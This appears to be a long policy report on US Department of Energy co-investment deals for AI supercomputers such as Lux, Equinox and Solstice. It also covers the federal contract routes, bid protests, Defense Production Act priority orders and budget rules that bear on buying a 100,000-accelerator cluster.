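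The department had promised Lux for early 2026, but it was still under construction at the end of July. AMD expected the first funded projects to start on it in October, according to a company statement also carried in StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026). Lux entered the TOP500 list at number 14 on 16 November, with 220.79 petaflops, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described it as live. Oak Ridge's page for Lux does not give an opening date, so the best estimate is between the start of October and 20 November, which is 11 to 13 months after the announcement and at least six months later than promised.

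A year is still far less than the five or six that Discovery will probably take, but the new kind of deal explains only part of the difference. Discovery's first 15 months went to choosing a vendor and settling terms, and a co-investment deal can skip much of that. The next two to three years are mainly a wait for unfinished chips, and an ordinary competition for MI355Xs would have avoided that wait too. The deal therefore saved at most 15 months, and in fact less, because AMD and the department must have negotiated for some time before announcing it.

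Lux also looks slow for its size compared with private clusters. xAI got 100,000 accelerators running in Memphis in a little over four months, and Abilene's builders took 19 months to get as many running on open land. Oak Ridge took about a year to get 4,000 running in a building it already had. Public machines and private clusters count as open at different stages, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but that can hardly account for most of a year. Buying a finished chip removes the longest delay in the exascale projects, but judging by Lux, a government buyer can still lose many months after that.

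The machine is also small by commercial standards. It runs at 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, about as fast as 10,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.475 million H100s.

### How the Lux deal divides the machine

Oak Ridge runs Lux on the department's behalf, as it does Frontier, and AMD invests alongside the department. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility offers 3.5 million node-hours a year on Lux, where one node-hour is an hour on a server with eight accelerators. That is equivalent to 400 nodes running around the clock. Lux has a little over 500, and the difference presumably covers maintenance, idle time and services that run permanently.

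Half of the node-hours go to the Genesis Mission, and companies and public bodies can pay to use the other half. AMD will use some of these hours for its own development and testing. It will pass some on to partners it chooses and help them tune their programs.

Outside customers pay the department's standard rate for confidential work at its facilities. Their projects can begin in any month and last from six months to five years. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 400 nodes for 18 days or 40 nodes for the full six months. Each node has eight accelerators, so the minimum is 1.4 million accelerator-hours, and each dollar in the hourly price per accelerator adds $1.4 million to the bill. Ten such purchases would fill the paid half of the machine for a year, even if AMD used none of it.

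The center advertises Lux as the only system that offers large numbers of GPUs without a long-term commitment. Six months is short by industry standards, but the minimum purchase still rules out most university groups. They would have to get time through the Genesis Mission, whose half of the machine will be crowded. By July 2026 the mission's consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities, according to Burt. If the mission's first 278 projects shared the government's half equally, each would have the equivalent of about six accelerators running all year. Many of them will not need Lux, and the laboratory can give a few projects much more than an equal share, but half of Lux is still a modest resource for a national program.

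The terms of AMD's investment are much less clear than the division of hours. The department said that public and private investment in Lux and Discovery totaled more than $1 billion, but did not break the figure down by machine or by source. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) likewise describes the two machines as parts of a single $1 billion deal. Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD will buy time on Lux from the laboratory on some sort of cost-recovery basis. If he is right, AMD is at least partly a customer that pays as the machine runs, and someone else may have had to finance the hardware at the start.

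Without those figures, nobody outside the deal can tell whether it saved the taxpayer money. A government that gives up half of a machine's hours saves money only if its partners cover more than half of the full cost, including electricity, staff and the building. Otherwise it could have bought a machine half the size for the same money or less and had all of its hours. One advantage of sharing the larger machine is that a government project can sometimes use nearly all of Lux for a single large job.

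Oracle was originally part of the deal. AMD's announcement (AMD, 2025) listed Oracle's cloud division as a developer of Lux alongside Oak Ridge, HPE and AMD itself, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility expected the machine to use Oracle's cloud infrastructure. Lockwood noticed that all references to Oracle were "quietly dropped around early 2026". *Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR)*, a March 2026 slide deck by the department's acting head of computing research, Finkel (2026), lists AMD as the only partner for Lux but still names Oracle and Nvidia for the Argonne machines. Oak Ridge's release of 16 November, carried by Targeted News Service, credits the laboratory, AMD and HPE with deploying Lux. Oracle's name disappeared at about the time Lux was supposed to open, but this does not prove that its departure caused the delay. In a competitive purchase, however, changing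 partners would normally mean amending a contract whose main terms were already public.

### Equinox and Solstice

The Argonne partnership had three phases. Oracle would give the department's researchers immediate access to Nvidia GPUs in its cloud. Equinox would follow with 10,000 GPUs, and then Solstice with 100,000. The Department of Energy planned to start building Equinox at once and receive it in 2026. *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) gave a narrower target of the first half of 2026. Scientists would use both machines to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science", so the partnership is the closest the department has come to planning a cluster for AI training.

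In June 2026, when Equinox was due to arrive, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". Equinox was to go into Argonne's existing computing building and Solstice elsewhere on the campus. In July, Argonne asked industry for advice on building and financing a 100,000-GPU center. The department had announced a machine of that size in October 2025, evidently before the partners had a complete financing plan.

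Size probably explains much of the difference in prospects between Equinox and Solstice. At about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, Equinox would draw around 19 megawatts, half of what Aurora used in its speed test. An existing supercomputing center could plausibly handle that with some new cooling and electrical work. Solstice would draw about 190 megawatts, which would require a new building and a large new power supply. Both systems use the same generation of chips, which Nvidia was already selling when the partners made the announcement, so for Solstice the chips are easier to arrange than the building, the electricity or the money.

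Nobody has published a price for either machine or said how the partners will divide the costs. The department referred only to "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would stand and what research it was for. Argonne has since said in general terms where it will stand, but who is paying is still unclear. The stated research uses cover almost every field in which the department works.

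It is also unclear who will be able to use the machines. The department has promised access for scientists at Argonne and across the country, and Argonne's director, Paul Kearns, spoke of preparing thousands of researchers. But neither has published what share of computing time Oracle, Nvidia or their customers will get. If the partners divided Solstice as AMD and the department divided Lux, public research would get the equivalent of 50,000 GPUs, half the reference purchase. Private investors who put in the $6 billion or more Argonne is seeking might well want a larger share than AMD has.

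At the same time, Argonne announced three smaller Nvidia machines called Tara, Minerva and Janus. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, they are part of an existing partnership with Nvidia, HPE and the technology supplier World Wide Technology. Tara and Minerva are for running finished models rather than training them, and Janus is for teaching people to use AI and supercomputers.

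### The public bill

Co-investment reduces the hardware bill, but the laboratories still need staff, electricity and suitable buildings. For 2027, the Department of Energy requested $1.2 billion for its new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which had received nothing for 2026. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* says the money would pay for operating new supercomputers and improving the laboratories' infrastructure.

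Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, identifies the machines as Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and notes that some of the money would go to quantum computing. The White House counted seven AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne. Adding Discovery, Tara, Minerva and Janus to Zhang's three would make seven, so both may be describing the same program. The money would come from funds Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects, which kept it out of the department's headline total.

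This is a large sum for machines that are supposed to rely on private investment. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research* requests $1,104 million for the department's entire main civilian computing program in 2027, including $490 million for the centers that run Frontier and Aurora. The new office therefore requested more than twice as much as both centers together, when the only one of its three machines near completion had 4,000 GPUs. Much of the request may be for one-time work such as substations and cooling, in which case the annual cost would fall later. Even then, the department would have to ask Congress for money under a co-investment deal, which would mainly change what the money is for.

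Discovery's funding is more secure. The same request funds it at the level in its approved performance baseline, and Congress can compare later costs and dates against that baseline. The only comparable public commitments for the co-investment machines so far are the dates and chip counts in the announcements. Lux and Equinox have both missed their dates.

### Private data centers on federal land

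The department is also offering private builders land for AI data centers at four of its sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It asked for proposals for the Oak Ridge site in October 2025, the month it announced Lux. FedScoop's *Energy reveals plans for two new AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge* reports that the request covered data centers and the power plants to supply them.

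Offering land eases two problems that slowed private projects, since a developer does not have to assemble a site from many owners and there are fewer neighbors to object. The federal government also controls the land where any new power plant would stand, but building and connecting the plant can take much longer than building a data center, as Meta found in Ohio.

Lux adds to the government's computing capacity because the laboratory operates it and half of its hours belong to a federal program. When the department only leases land for a data center, it receives rent but can use the computers only if the lease gives it that right. It would have to secure that right before construction, because developers usually sign up large customers in advance to finance their buildings, and those customers may take all the capacity for years.

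The lease would also have to bind the company that owns the chips. At Abilene, the developer, the owner of the chips and their user are three different companies. If a similar group built on federal land, a developer's promise to reserve 10% of the computing for the government would be of little use unless the chip owner also agreed. At a 100,000-GPU site, that 10% would be two and a half times the size of Lux. A well-written lease could therefore give the government more computing than its first co-investment deal did, at little cost for hardware, but with less control over how the machine was run.

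### Speed, competition and control

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the deals "a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships". The strongest argument for them is speed. Choosing Discovery's builder took 15 months, and by Epoch AI's figures, the largest private cluster more than triples in computing power in that time. A department that wants to keep up might reasonably accept a worse price to avoid that delay. Companies can also contribute money that Congress has not provided, and they gain more than computing time. AMD, for example, gets a large public machine on which to develop its software and demonstrate its products.

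The main drawback of the Lux deal is the loss of competition. The department described Discovery as the result of a competitive process and Lux as something different. Without rival bids, it had no direct way to find out whether Nvidia or another supplier would have offered more computing or asked for fewer of the machine's hours. It had made a similar choice with Aurora in 2017, when it gave Intel a larger order without asking for new bids. Lux was less risky because the MI355X already existed and the department could compare AMD's terms with commercial prices. The deal ties Oak Ridge more closely to AMD, which also supplies Frontier and Discovery, but the department as a whole still has two suppliers because Argonne's partnership is with Nvidia.

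A competition need not take as long as Discovery's did. Vendors had less than two months to bid, and almost 14 more months passed before the department announced the winner, though it may have chosen one earlier. Much of that time presumably went to evaluating and negotiating over chips that did not exist yet. For chips already on sale, a laboratory could run its own programs on each bidder's hardware and compare prices within weeks. A short competition, with the division of hours as one of the terms on which companies bid, might have kept most of the speed of the Lux deal. The public would also have learned what AMD was paying.

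Publishing the terms of a deal would take almost no time. The laboratories disclosed the approximate prices of Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora, so anyone can compare their cost per accelerator and see who bore the loss when a project failed, but nobody can do this for Lux. Publishing the total federal contribution and the company's share of the hours would reveal little that companies have good reason to keep private, such as the discount on a chip they sell to others. Oak Ridge has already published the company's share.

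Control would matter more for a training cluster than it does for Lux. Oak Ridge schedules the jobs and applies the same security rules as on Frontier, so the government has not given up control of the machine. But it has promised half of the hours to others, and some paid projects could run for five years, about as long as the hardware's normal accounting life. Scientists can usually wait their turn, but a government training a frontier model would need most of a cluster for months without interruption, possibly at short notice. It would have to reserve the right to that time in the original agreement, and a partner would want payment in return, because customers pay less for computing time that the government can take back.

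## Contract routes for buying 100,000 accelerators

The Department of Energy avoided a bidding contest for Lux, a machine with about 4,000 accelerators. Avoiding one would be harder for a federal buyer with $5 billion to spend on 100,000 accelerators. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 makes open competition the default for federal purchases and lets losing companies enforce that rule. Several legal routes could still produce a signed contract within a few months. But in 2026 chip makers had already sold the year's output, so a contract would not have been enough to get the chips quickly.

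The times below run from the request for proposals, or from the decision to buy if there is no request, to the contract award. They are for a buyer that already has the money and a site and wants chips that are on sale.

### Open competition

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases. Any agency can use the FAR's procedure for negotiated competition, the usual method for large, complicated orders. The agency studies the market, writes an acquisition plan and publishes a notice at least 15 days before issuing its request for proposals. Companies normally get at least 30 days to bid. Evaluators then compare price and quality, and the contracting officer, who has the legal power to sign the contract, can drop the weakest bidders, negotiate with the rest and ask for final offers.

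The compulsory waiting periods are short, and most of the time goes into writing requirements, evaluating bids and getting approvals. The Pentagon took 15 months from request to award on its JEDI cloud contract, which it cancelled in 2021 after lawsuits. Chips already on sale should need less technical evaluation than a new cloud service, but a $5 billion award would attract many reviewers. Nine to 15 months is a reasonable estimate.

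The FAR has simpler rules for commercial products, and a GPU rack that any company can order should qualify. The agency can combine the notice of the purchase with the request for bids, allow less than 30 days for bids and accept many of the seller's usual terms. The price is normally fixed, and the seller does not have to certify its costs. These terms suit a company like Nvidia. But without certified costs, the agency has to judge the price by what other customers pay, and published estimates for a GB300 rack range from $4 million to $5 million.

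Commercial buying still requires a competition, because the procedures that relax competition rules the most apply only to purchases of up to several million dollars. An agency with a clear specification might award a contract in five to nine months. The Energy Department's recent machine purchases are little help in checking this estimate, since they either involved chips still in development or were made without competition.

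An agency that asks for Nvidia GPUs by name must explain in writing why no other chip will do. It may have a good reason, such as software its staff have already written for those GPUs, but a company that builds systems around AMD's chips could challenge the request before anyone bids.

### Bid protests

Such a challenge is called a bid protest. Most go to GAO, which says Congress asked it in the 1984 act to settle them quickly and inexpensively. The protester must be an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the result. Dell, HPE or Supermicro could protest over the reference purchase if they bid for it, but a chip maker that only supplied one of the bidders could not. A company must object to the terms of a request before bids are due, and it generally must object to an award within ten days of learning of the problem.

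A protest filed before the award stops the agency from signing the contract. If the protest comes after the award but promptly, usually within ten days of the award or five days of the agency's explanation to the losing bidders, the agency must tell the winner to stop work. The stay doesn't need a judge's approval and lasts until GAO rules. GAO has 100 days to rule and reports that it met this deadline in every case in fiscal year 2026. At the growth rate measured by Epoch AI, the largest private site's computing power grows by nearly 40% in 100 days.

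A government shutdown can extend the wait. When GAO closed for 43 days in October and November 2025, it extended the deadlines for the 249 protests in progress by up to 43 days. A company that protested just before a similar shutdown could therefore hold up the reference purchase for 143 days.

The agency can override the stay by finding in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances will not allow it to wait. After an award, it can instead find that going ahead is in the government's best interests. The protester can challenge either finding in the Court of Federal Claims. If the agency relies on the best-interests finding, GAO must recommend any remedy without considering the cost of canceling the contract, which could be very high with thousands of racks already on their way.

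Bid protesters seldom win a ruling, but they often obtain some form of relief. Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) lists 1,688 new cases for fiscal year 2025. GAO ruled on the merits of 380 and upheld 53, or 14%. Protesters obtained relief in 52% of cases, mostly because agencies corrected a problem before GAO ruled. These figures cover purchases of all sizes. A company that has just lost a $5 billion contract has far more reason to protest than the average losing bidder, so a sensible buyer would allow time for a protest.

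A losing bidder can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Suing there does not trigger an automatic stay, and the court has no 100-day deadline to decide the case, but a judge can order the agency to halt the procurement until the case ends.

### Orders under existing contracts

An agency can save time by ordering through a contract that another part of the government has negotiated. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, maintains schedules of approved suppliers and prices that all agencies can use. NASA runs similar contracts for computer equipment, called SEWP. Suppliers have already competed for a place on these contracts, so the buyer only has to invite quotes from them and choose one.

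Agencies can place ordinary equipment orders this way within weeks. An order for 100,000 accelerators could plausibly take two to five months, because suppliers would need longer to secure chips and financing, and the agency would need time to test what they offered. Many of the suppliers are resellers, and few of them could finance a $5 billion order.

The legal risk is that the order goes beyond what the original contract covers. Racks, networking and installation probably fit, but a new substation or building probably does not, so the buyer would need separate contracts for the site. GAO hears protests over schedule orders of any size. For orders under contracts like SEWP, it hears protests above $10 million at civilian agencies and above $35 million at the Defense Department. An order for 100,000 accelerators would exceed both thresholds.

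### Buying through a laboratory

The Energy Department's laboratory contractors buy under their own purchasing rules, which the department reviews and which call for effective competition. Other agencies can pay a laboratory to do work for them, so the Pentagon could in principle use this route too.

GAO normally refuses to hear protests about a laboratory contractor's subcontracts, because the contractor makes the award instead of the agency. A losing vendor can complain to the laboratory or sue in an ordinary court, but neither automatically stops the work. This is a considerable advantage over a direct federal purchase when the buyer is in a hurry.

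The laboratories took 13 to 16 months to get from a request for proposals to a contract award for Frontier, El Capitan and Discovery, whose chips were all still in development. Four to eight months might be enough for chips already on sale.

The department's approval is the main uncertainty. The subcontract would be about eight times as large as Frontier's and would probably have to pass the department's five critical decisions. Making those decisions one after another could take longer than the competition.

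### Other transactions

An other transaction is a federal agreement that is exempt from most procurement rules. Congress has authorized the Defense and Energy Departments and a few other agencies to use these agreements, under conditions that vary by agency.

The Pentagon can use an other transaction agreement for a prototype, which can be a new military application of commercial technology. In most cases, either a company that does little traditional defense work must play a significant part, or private partners must pay at least a third of the cost. Many large technology companies meet the first condition. In 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

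For the reference purchase, the Pentagon might invite proposals for a 5,000-accelerator cluster and set a test, such as training a military model to a given standard within a month. If the cluster passed, the department could order the other 95,000 accelerators from the same company without a second competition, provided it had chosen the company competitively. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, aims to sign prototype agreements within 60 to 90 days. Including the time for the test and the production agreement, a fair estimate for the full cluster is nine to 15 months, although the buyer could use the small one much earlier.

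An earlier computing contract ran into trouble in the move from prototype to production. In February 2018 the Army gave REAN Cloud a production agreement worth up to $950 million, following a small prototype. The Pentagon soon cut the ceiling to $65 million. Oracle protested, and GAO ruled that REAN had not completed the prototype project and that the original agreement had not provided for production. Congress later relaxed the rule about giving notice of production, but the Pentagon still has to show that the prototype succeeded. GAO does not normally review who wins an other transaction, but it does consider whether the agency was entitled to use one, so a company could argue that 95,000 standard GPUs are simply a bulk purchase.

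The Energy Department's authority fits the reference purchase less well. Congress wrote it for research, development and demonstration, and it has no equivalent of the Pentagon's production step. To use it, the department must find that an ordinary contract or grant is not feasible or appropriate. Private partners should also pay at least half where practicable, which would be at least $2.5 billion for a $5 billion cluster. They would presumably want computing time in return, as AMD did for Lux. Negotiating such a deal might take six to 12 months.

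### Awards without competition

The 1984 act has seven exceptions that let an agency skip open competition. An agency can buy from a single company if no other can meet its need, but this would be hard to argue for GPUs, since several companies sell complete Nvidia systems and AMD sells a rival chip. An agency can also limit competition when its need is so urgent that a delay would cause the government serious harm. Poor planning does not count as urgency, and a contract signed under this exception normally cannot last more than a year. An agency could buy the racks under such a contract, but it would probably need a separate competition for most of the maintenance.

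The national security exception applies only when revealing what the agency needs would damage security. A purchase does not qualify merely because it is classified. Even when the exception applies, the agency must seek offers from as many companies as practicable. A determined administration might prefer the public-interest exception. The head of the agency must personally approve its use and notify Congress at least 30 days before the award.

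Officials could award a contract without competition in one to four months, but it can take longer. The Energy Department took about 18 months to renegotiate the Aurora supercomputer contract with Intel alone. Excluded companies can also protest to GAO. If GAO finds the justification for skipping competition inadequate, the agency may have to start over and hold one.

### The rewritten regulation and recent defense acts

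The Trump administration began rewriting the FAR in 2025. Agencies adopted interim versions of its parts as each appeared and have already issued requests and contracts under them. The permanent rules are following more slowly. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that the council proposed the first four of 12 planned rules on 23 June 2026, covering 20 parts. Some of the proposals go further than the interim versions, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

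The White House budget office presents the rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) as a way to deliver faster and attract stronger competition (OMB, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that its main practical effect is to give contracting officers more discretion. One proposal, described in the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), would let agencies decide whether to announce awards above $5.5 million, though they would still have to post them on the government's contracting website. An experienced official could use the wider discretion to write a shorter request and spend less time on internal documents.

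That might save some weeks on the reference purchase. The rewrite cannot remove the duty to compete, the automatic stay or the 100-day limit, because they are set by statute. According to a list from the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the government, the June proposals covered competition and protests but not commercial buying, negotiated contracts or schedules. Those three still depended on interim text at that point.

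Congress has also been changing the rules for defense purchases. President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). MeriTalk reported that the act's sponsors promised "the most significant acquisition reforms in a generation". The reforms mainly concern the Pentagon, so they would do little for an Energy Department cluster.

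One provision would impose financial penalties on some unsuccessful protesters. In Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), three lawyers argue that the figures do not support the need for it, since GAO received fewer protests in fiscal year 2025 and more of them led to some relief or correction. The penalty would probably not deter a company that had just lost $5 billion of business, whatever its effect on small disputes.

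### Priority over commercial customers

None of these contracts would by itself move the government ahead of the chip makers' other customers. Morgan (2026), in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*, reported in July that AMD and Nvidia had long since sold every GPU they could make for the rest of the year, and estimated that Microsoft alone was spending $5 billion to $10 billion on AMD racks. A federal buyer that signed in December 2026 would therefore expect chips from 2027 production at the earliest, or later if other customers had already reserved those.

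The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to fill orders that promote the national defense before its other orders. Such an order is rated either DO or DX. DX is reserved for programs of the highest national priority and takes precedence over DO. A supplier must generally accept a rated order for something it already sells, and it may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. The Act also protects the supplier from damages claims by customers whose deliveries are late as a result.

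This power is well established. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes it from the broader powers, largely untested in court, to force a company to accept new kinds of work or to control how goods are distributed. He wrote after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over limits on the military use of its models. An order for standard GPUs on normal terms would have a much stronger legal basis.

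The Frontier supercomputer is the nearest precedent for buying AI chips with priority-rated orders. Such orders secured most of its processors, and its accelerators can also train AI models. No published account describes a rated order for a dedicated AI training cluster, but agencies routinely place rated orders and seldom announce them. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that the government could use the Defense Production Act both to acquire and to pay for GPUs for a public cloud.

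The buyer would first have to show that the cluster serves the national defense. Under the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), a civilian science office applies through the head of its contracting office to the department's emergency-response office, which approves the rating. The nuclear weapons agency has its own process, tied to Defense Department programs. A cluster for weapons research should qualify easily, but one for open science would need a more elaborate argument.

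If both agencies paid for the cluster, the whole purchase might get the higher of their ratings. The department requires this for a single item with several funders, but only if dividing the item would make it useless. A cluster is easy to buy rack by rack, so the rule may not apply.

According to GAO's *Defense Production Act*, an agency also may not use a rating to get more than national defense requires, or sooner than it requires. An agency that wanted 100,000 accelerators mainly to keep up with private companies would have to explain why defense needed that many by that date. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists a required finding that the material is scarce, essential to defense and unobtainable in the normal way without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The statute ties that finding to controlling a material's general distribution,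 so a single order may not need it. GPUs would probably have met the scarcity test in the 2026 market anyway.

A rating can change who gets chips first, but it cannot increase the supply. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for Nvidia and AMD in Taiwan, where the Act does not bind it. In practice, the government would be taking chips that Nvidia or AMD had promised to other customers. Those customers would probably object to the delay, but the industry could absorb the loss, since the reference purchase is less than a quarter of the 440,000 accelerators that Colossus 2 had by June 2026.

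Priority ratings for power equipment may be more useful than ratings for chips. In March 2026 an executive order changed which officials hold the Defense Production Act's powers, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* reports that the order gave the Energy Department direct authority over contracts for energy needs. The department could try to use that authority for transformers or turbines, which have delayed some private sites longer than chips have.

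The Act may soon lapse. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The extension was part of a stopgap funding law that the president signed in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has let most of the Act's powers lapse before, in October and November 2025 and for ten months in 1990 and 1991, according to the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense.

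While the Act is lapsed, agencies cannot sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, they can arguably still place rated orders under a framework contract that already has a rating. A buyer that expects to need priority would therefore benefit from signing a rated framework contract before the Act expires, even if it orders the chips later.

A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. The new condition might not be much of an obstacle, because presidents often declare national emergencies, as President Trump did over energy in January 2025. However, a cluster for AI research would still have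 to address the declared emergency.

### Time and legal risk by route

A GAO protest could add up to 100 days to any route where protests are allowed, or more if the agency had to repeat part of the competition. The times cover only the contract award and do not include the wait for chips.

| Route | Months to award | Basis | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated competition | 9–15 | Estimate | Protest and automatic stay |
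| Competition under commercial rules | 5–9 | Estimate | Protest over a specification that favors one chip maker |
| Order under a GSA schedule or SEWP | 2–5 | Estimate | Order exceeds the scope of the existing contract |
| Laboratory contractor, chips in development | 13–16 | Record of Frontier, El Capitan and Discovery | Department withholds or delays approval |
| Laboratory contractor, chips on sale | 4–8 | Estimate | Department withholds or delays approval |
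| Pentagon other transaction, prototype and full cluster | 9–15 | Estimate | GAO rejects the step from prototype to production |
| Energy Department other transaction | 6–12 | Estimate | Purchase does not qualify as research or demonstration |
| Award without competition | 1–4 | Estimate | GAO rejects the justification |

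## Paying for a cluster under federal budget rules

The award times for the contract routes do not include the time a buyer needs to get the money. An agency that asks for $5 billion through the ordinary budget process will wait about two years for it, longer than any of those routes should take for chips already on sale. Federal lease rules remove most of the advantage of leasing as a way to spread the cost over several budgets.

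### From the first request to the first payment

The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September, and agencies start planning for each one about 18 months ahead. A program office that proposed the reference cluster in March 2027 would normally be aiming for the fiscal year 2029 budget. Its department would settle priorities over the summer and send a request in September to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB usually replies in late November, and the president's budget is due in Congress in February. House and Senate committees then write the spending bills. Once a bill is law, OMB releases the money to the agency in portions, a step called apportionment.

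| Step | Reference purchase | Months from start | Fiscal 2027 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program office proposes the cluster | March 2027 | 0 | — |
| Department sends its request to OMB | September 2027 | 6 | — |
| President sends the budget to Congress | February 2028 | 11 | April 2026 |
| House committee reports its bill | May 2028 | 14 | by late May 2026 |
| Fiscal year begins | October 2028 | 19 | October 2026, under a stopgap |
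| Appropriation becomes law | January 2029 | 22 | not by early December 2026 |
| Agency signs the contract | February 2029 | 23 | — |
| First racks arrive and the agency pays for them | March 2029 | 24 | — |

The timeline in the table is based on Congress passing full-year funding about as late as it did for fiscal 2026, when the Energy Department got its money in January. The first payment could come after about 21 months if Congress finished on time, or after more than 24 months if the chip maker had no stock to deliver.

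The agency can start its competition during this wait, as the laboratories did with Frontier. A competition of five to nine months for existing chips would fit between the president's budget in February 2028 and the appropriation in January 2029. The cluster's start date would then depend on the budget. If Epoch AI's trend held, the largest private site would grow about elevenfold over the 24 months.

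The Genesis Mission shows that a program launched out of step with the budget calendar can wait a year or more for Congress to pass a budget that fully includes it. President Trump created the mission in November 2025, two months after agencies normally send their budget requests to OMB. The 2027 budget was the first to include it fully, and Congress had not passed that budget a year after the mission began. Darío Gil, the mission's director, has warned that the government has too little supercomputing for AI and no time to spare, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

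### What an agency may sign

The Antideficiency Act bars federal officials from committing money that Congress hasn't provided, unless another law allows it. A contract counts against the budget when the agency signs it, even if the bills arrive years later. An agency with $1.3 billion therefore can't sign a $5 billion contract and plan to ask Congress for the rest over the next three years. Officials who knowingly break the Act risk fines and prison, although prosecutions are almost unknown.

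OMB also has a full-funding rule for major equipment and buildings, set out in *Appendix J—Principles of Budgeting for Capital Asset Acquisitions* (2025). Before an agency commits money to a project, it should have enough for the whole project or for a "useful segment", a part that will work even if Congress never funds the rest. The rule prevents an agency from starting a project with a small down payment and leaving later Congresses to choose between paying the balance and abandoning it half-built.

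A GPU cluster is easier to divide into useful segments than a ship. A buyer could request $1.25 billion each year for 25,000 accelerators. But by the time the last segment opened, the first would be three years into its five-year life, and the cluster might contain several generations of chips. Racks are also useless without power, so on empty land the first segment would have to include at least part of the $3.5 billion for the building, cooling and power supply.

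Appropriations also expire, some at the end of the fiscal year unless the agency has committed the money. Pentagon procurement money normally lasts three years, and Congress usually lets the Energy Department's Office of Science keep its money until it is spent. This longer availability would help if a bid protest delayed the reference purchase, because the agency would not have to rush the award before 30 September.

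A long lease can also outlast the money set aside for it, because an agency has only five fiscal years after funds expire to use them to pay bills under existing contracts. Suppose an agency signs a five-year lease in March 2029 with money that expires that September. If the term starts at once, the last annual rent is due in March 2034, before the cutoff at the end of September 2034. If the chips arrive a year late and delay the start of the term, the last payment is due in March 2035, after the cutoff. OMB advises agencies to ask Congress for wording that keeps the money available for the whole lease.

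### Stopgap laws and shutdowns

Congress rarely finishes its spending bills by 1 October, so it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends last year's funding for weeks or months. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) drafted the fiscal 2027 stopgap to cover only projects and activities "that were conducted in fiscal year 2026". The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists the standard restrictions. Agencies may not start new activities and may spend only the minimum needed to continue existing ones. The Defense Department also may not begin multi-year purchases or speed up production.

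The reference purchase could not start under these terms unless Congress wrote in an exception. A project already under way can continue, but it can run into trouble if it needs much more money than it received the year before. Computer purchases often need such an increase because the largest bills arrive with the hardware. Discovery, for example, is due for delivery in 2028, so a long stopgap that year would be more awkward for Oak Ridge than the current one.

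A stopgap funding law can also last all year. The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* counts four laws since 2000 that provided full-year stopgap funding in place of at least one regular spending bill. Unless Congress made an exception, a new cluster would then have to wait for the next budget, adding 12 months to a process that already takes 24.

A funding gap occurs when Congress passes neither a regular appropriations bill nor a stopgap, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* explains. The Antideficiency Act then stops most work that depends on new money, except work to protect life and property. Agencies can still use money left from earlier years. Laboratory contractors can usually keep their supercomputers running for some weeks because they work with funds that the department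 has already committed.

The fiscal 2026 shutdown lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which paid for El Capitan, furloughed about 1,400 federal employees. There is little evidence that any supercomputer stopped. The Energy Department announced Lux and Discovery on the 27th day of the shutdown and Equinox and Solstice on the 28th. Lux later missed its opening date, but nobody has published evidence that the shutdown was a cause.

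The late budget probably mattered more to new projects than the shutdown. A second stopgap followed the shutdown, and the department did not get its regular 2026 appropriation until January. An agency with a new cluster in that budget would have lost almost four months of the fiscal year before it could sign a contract for it.

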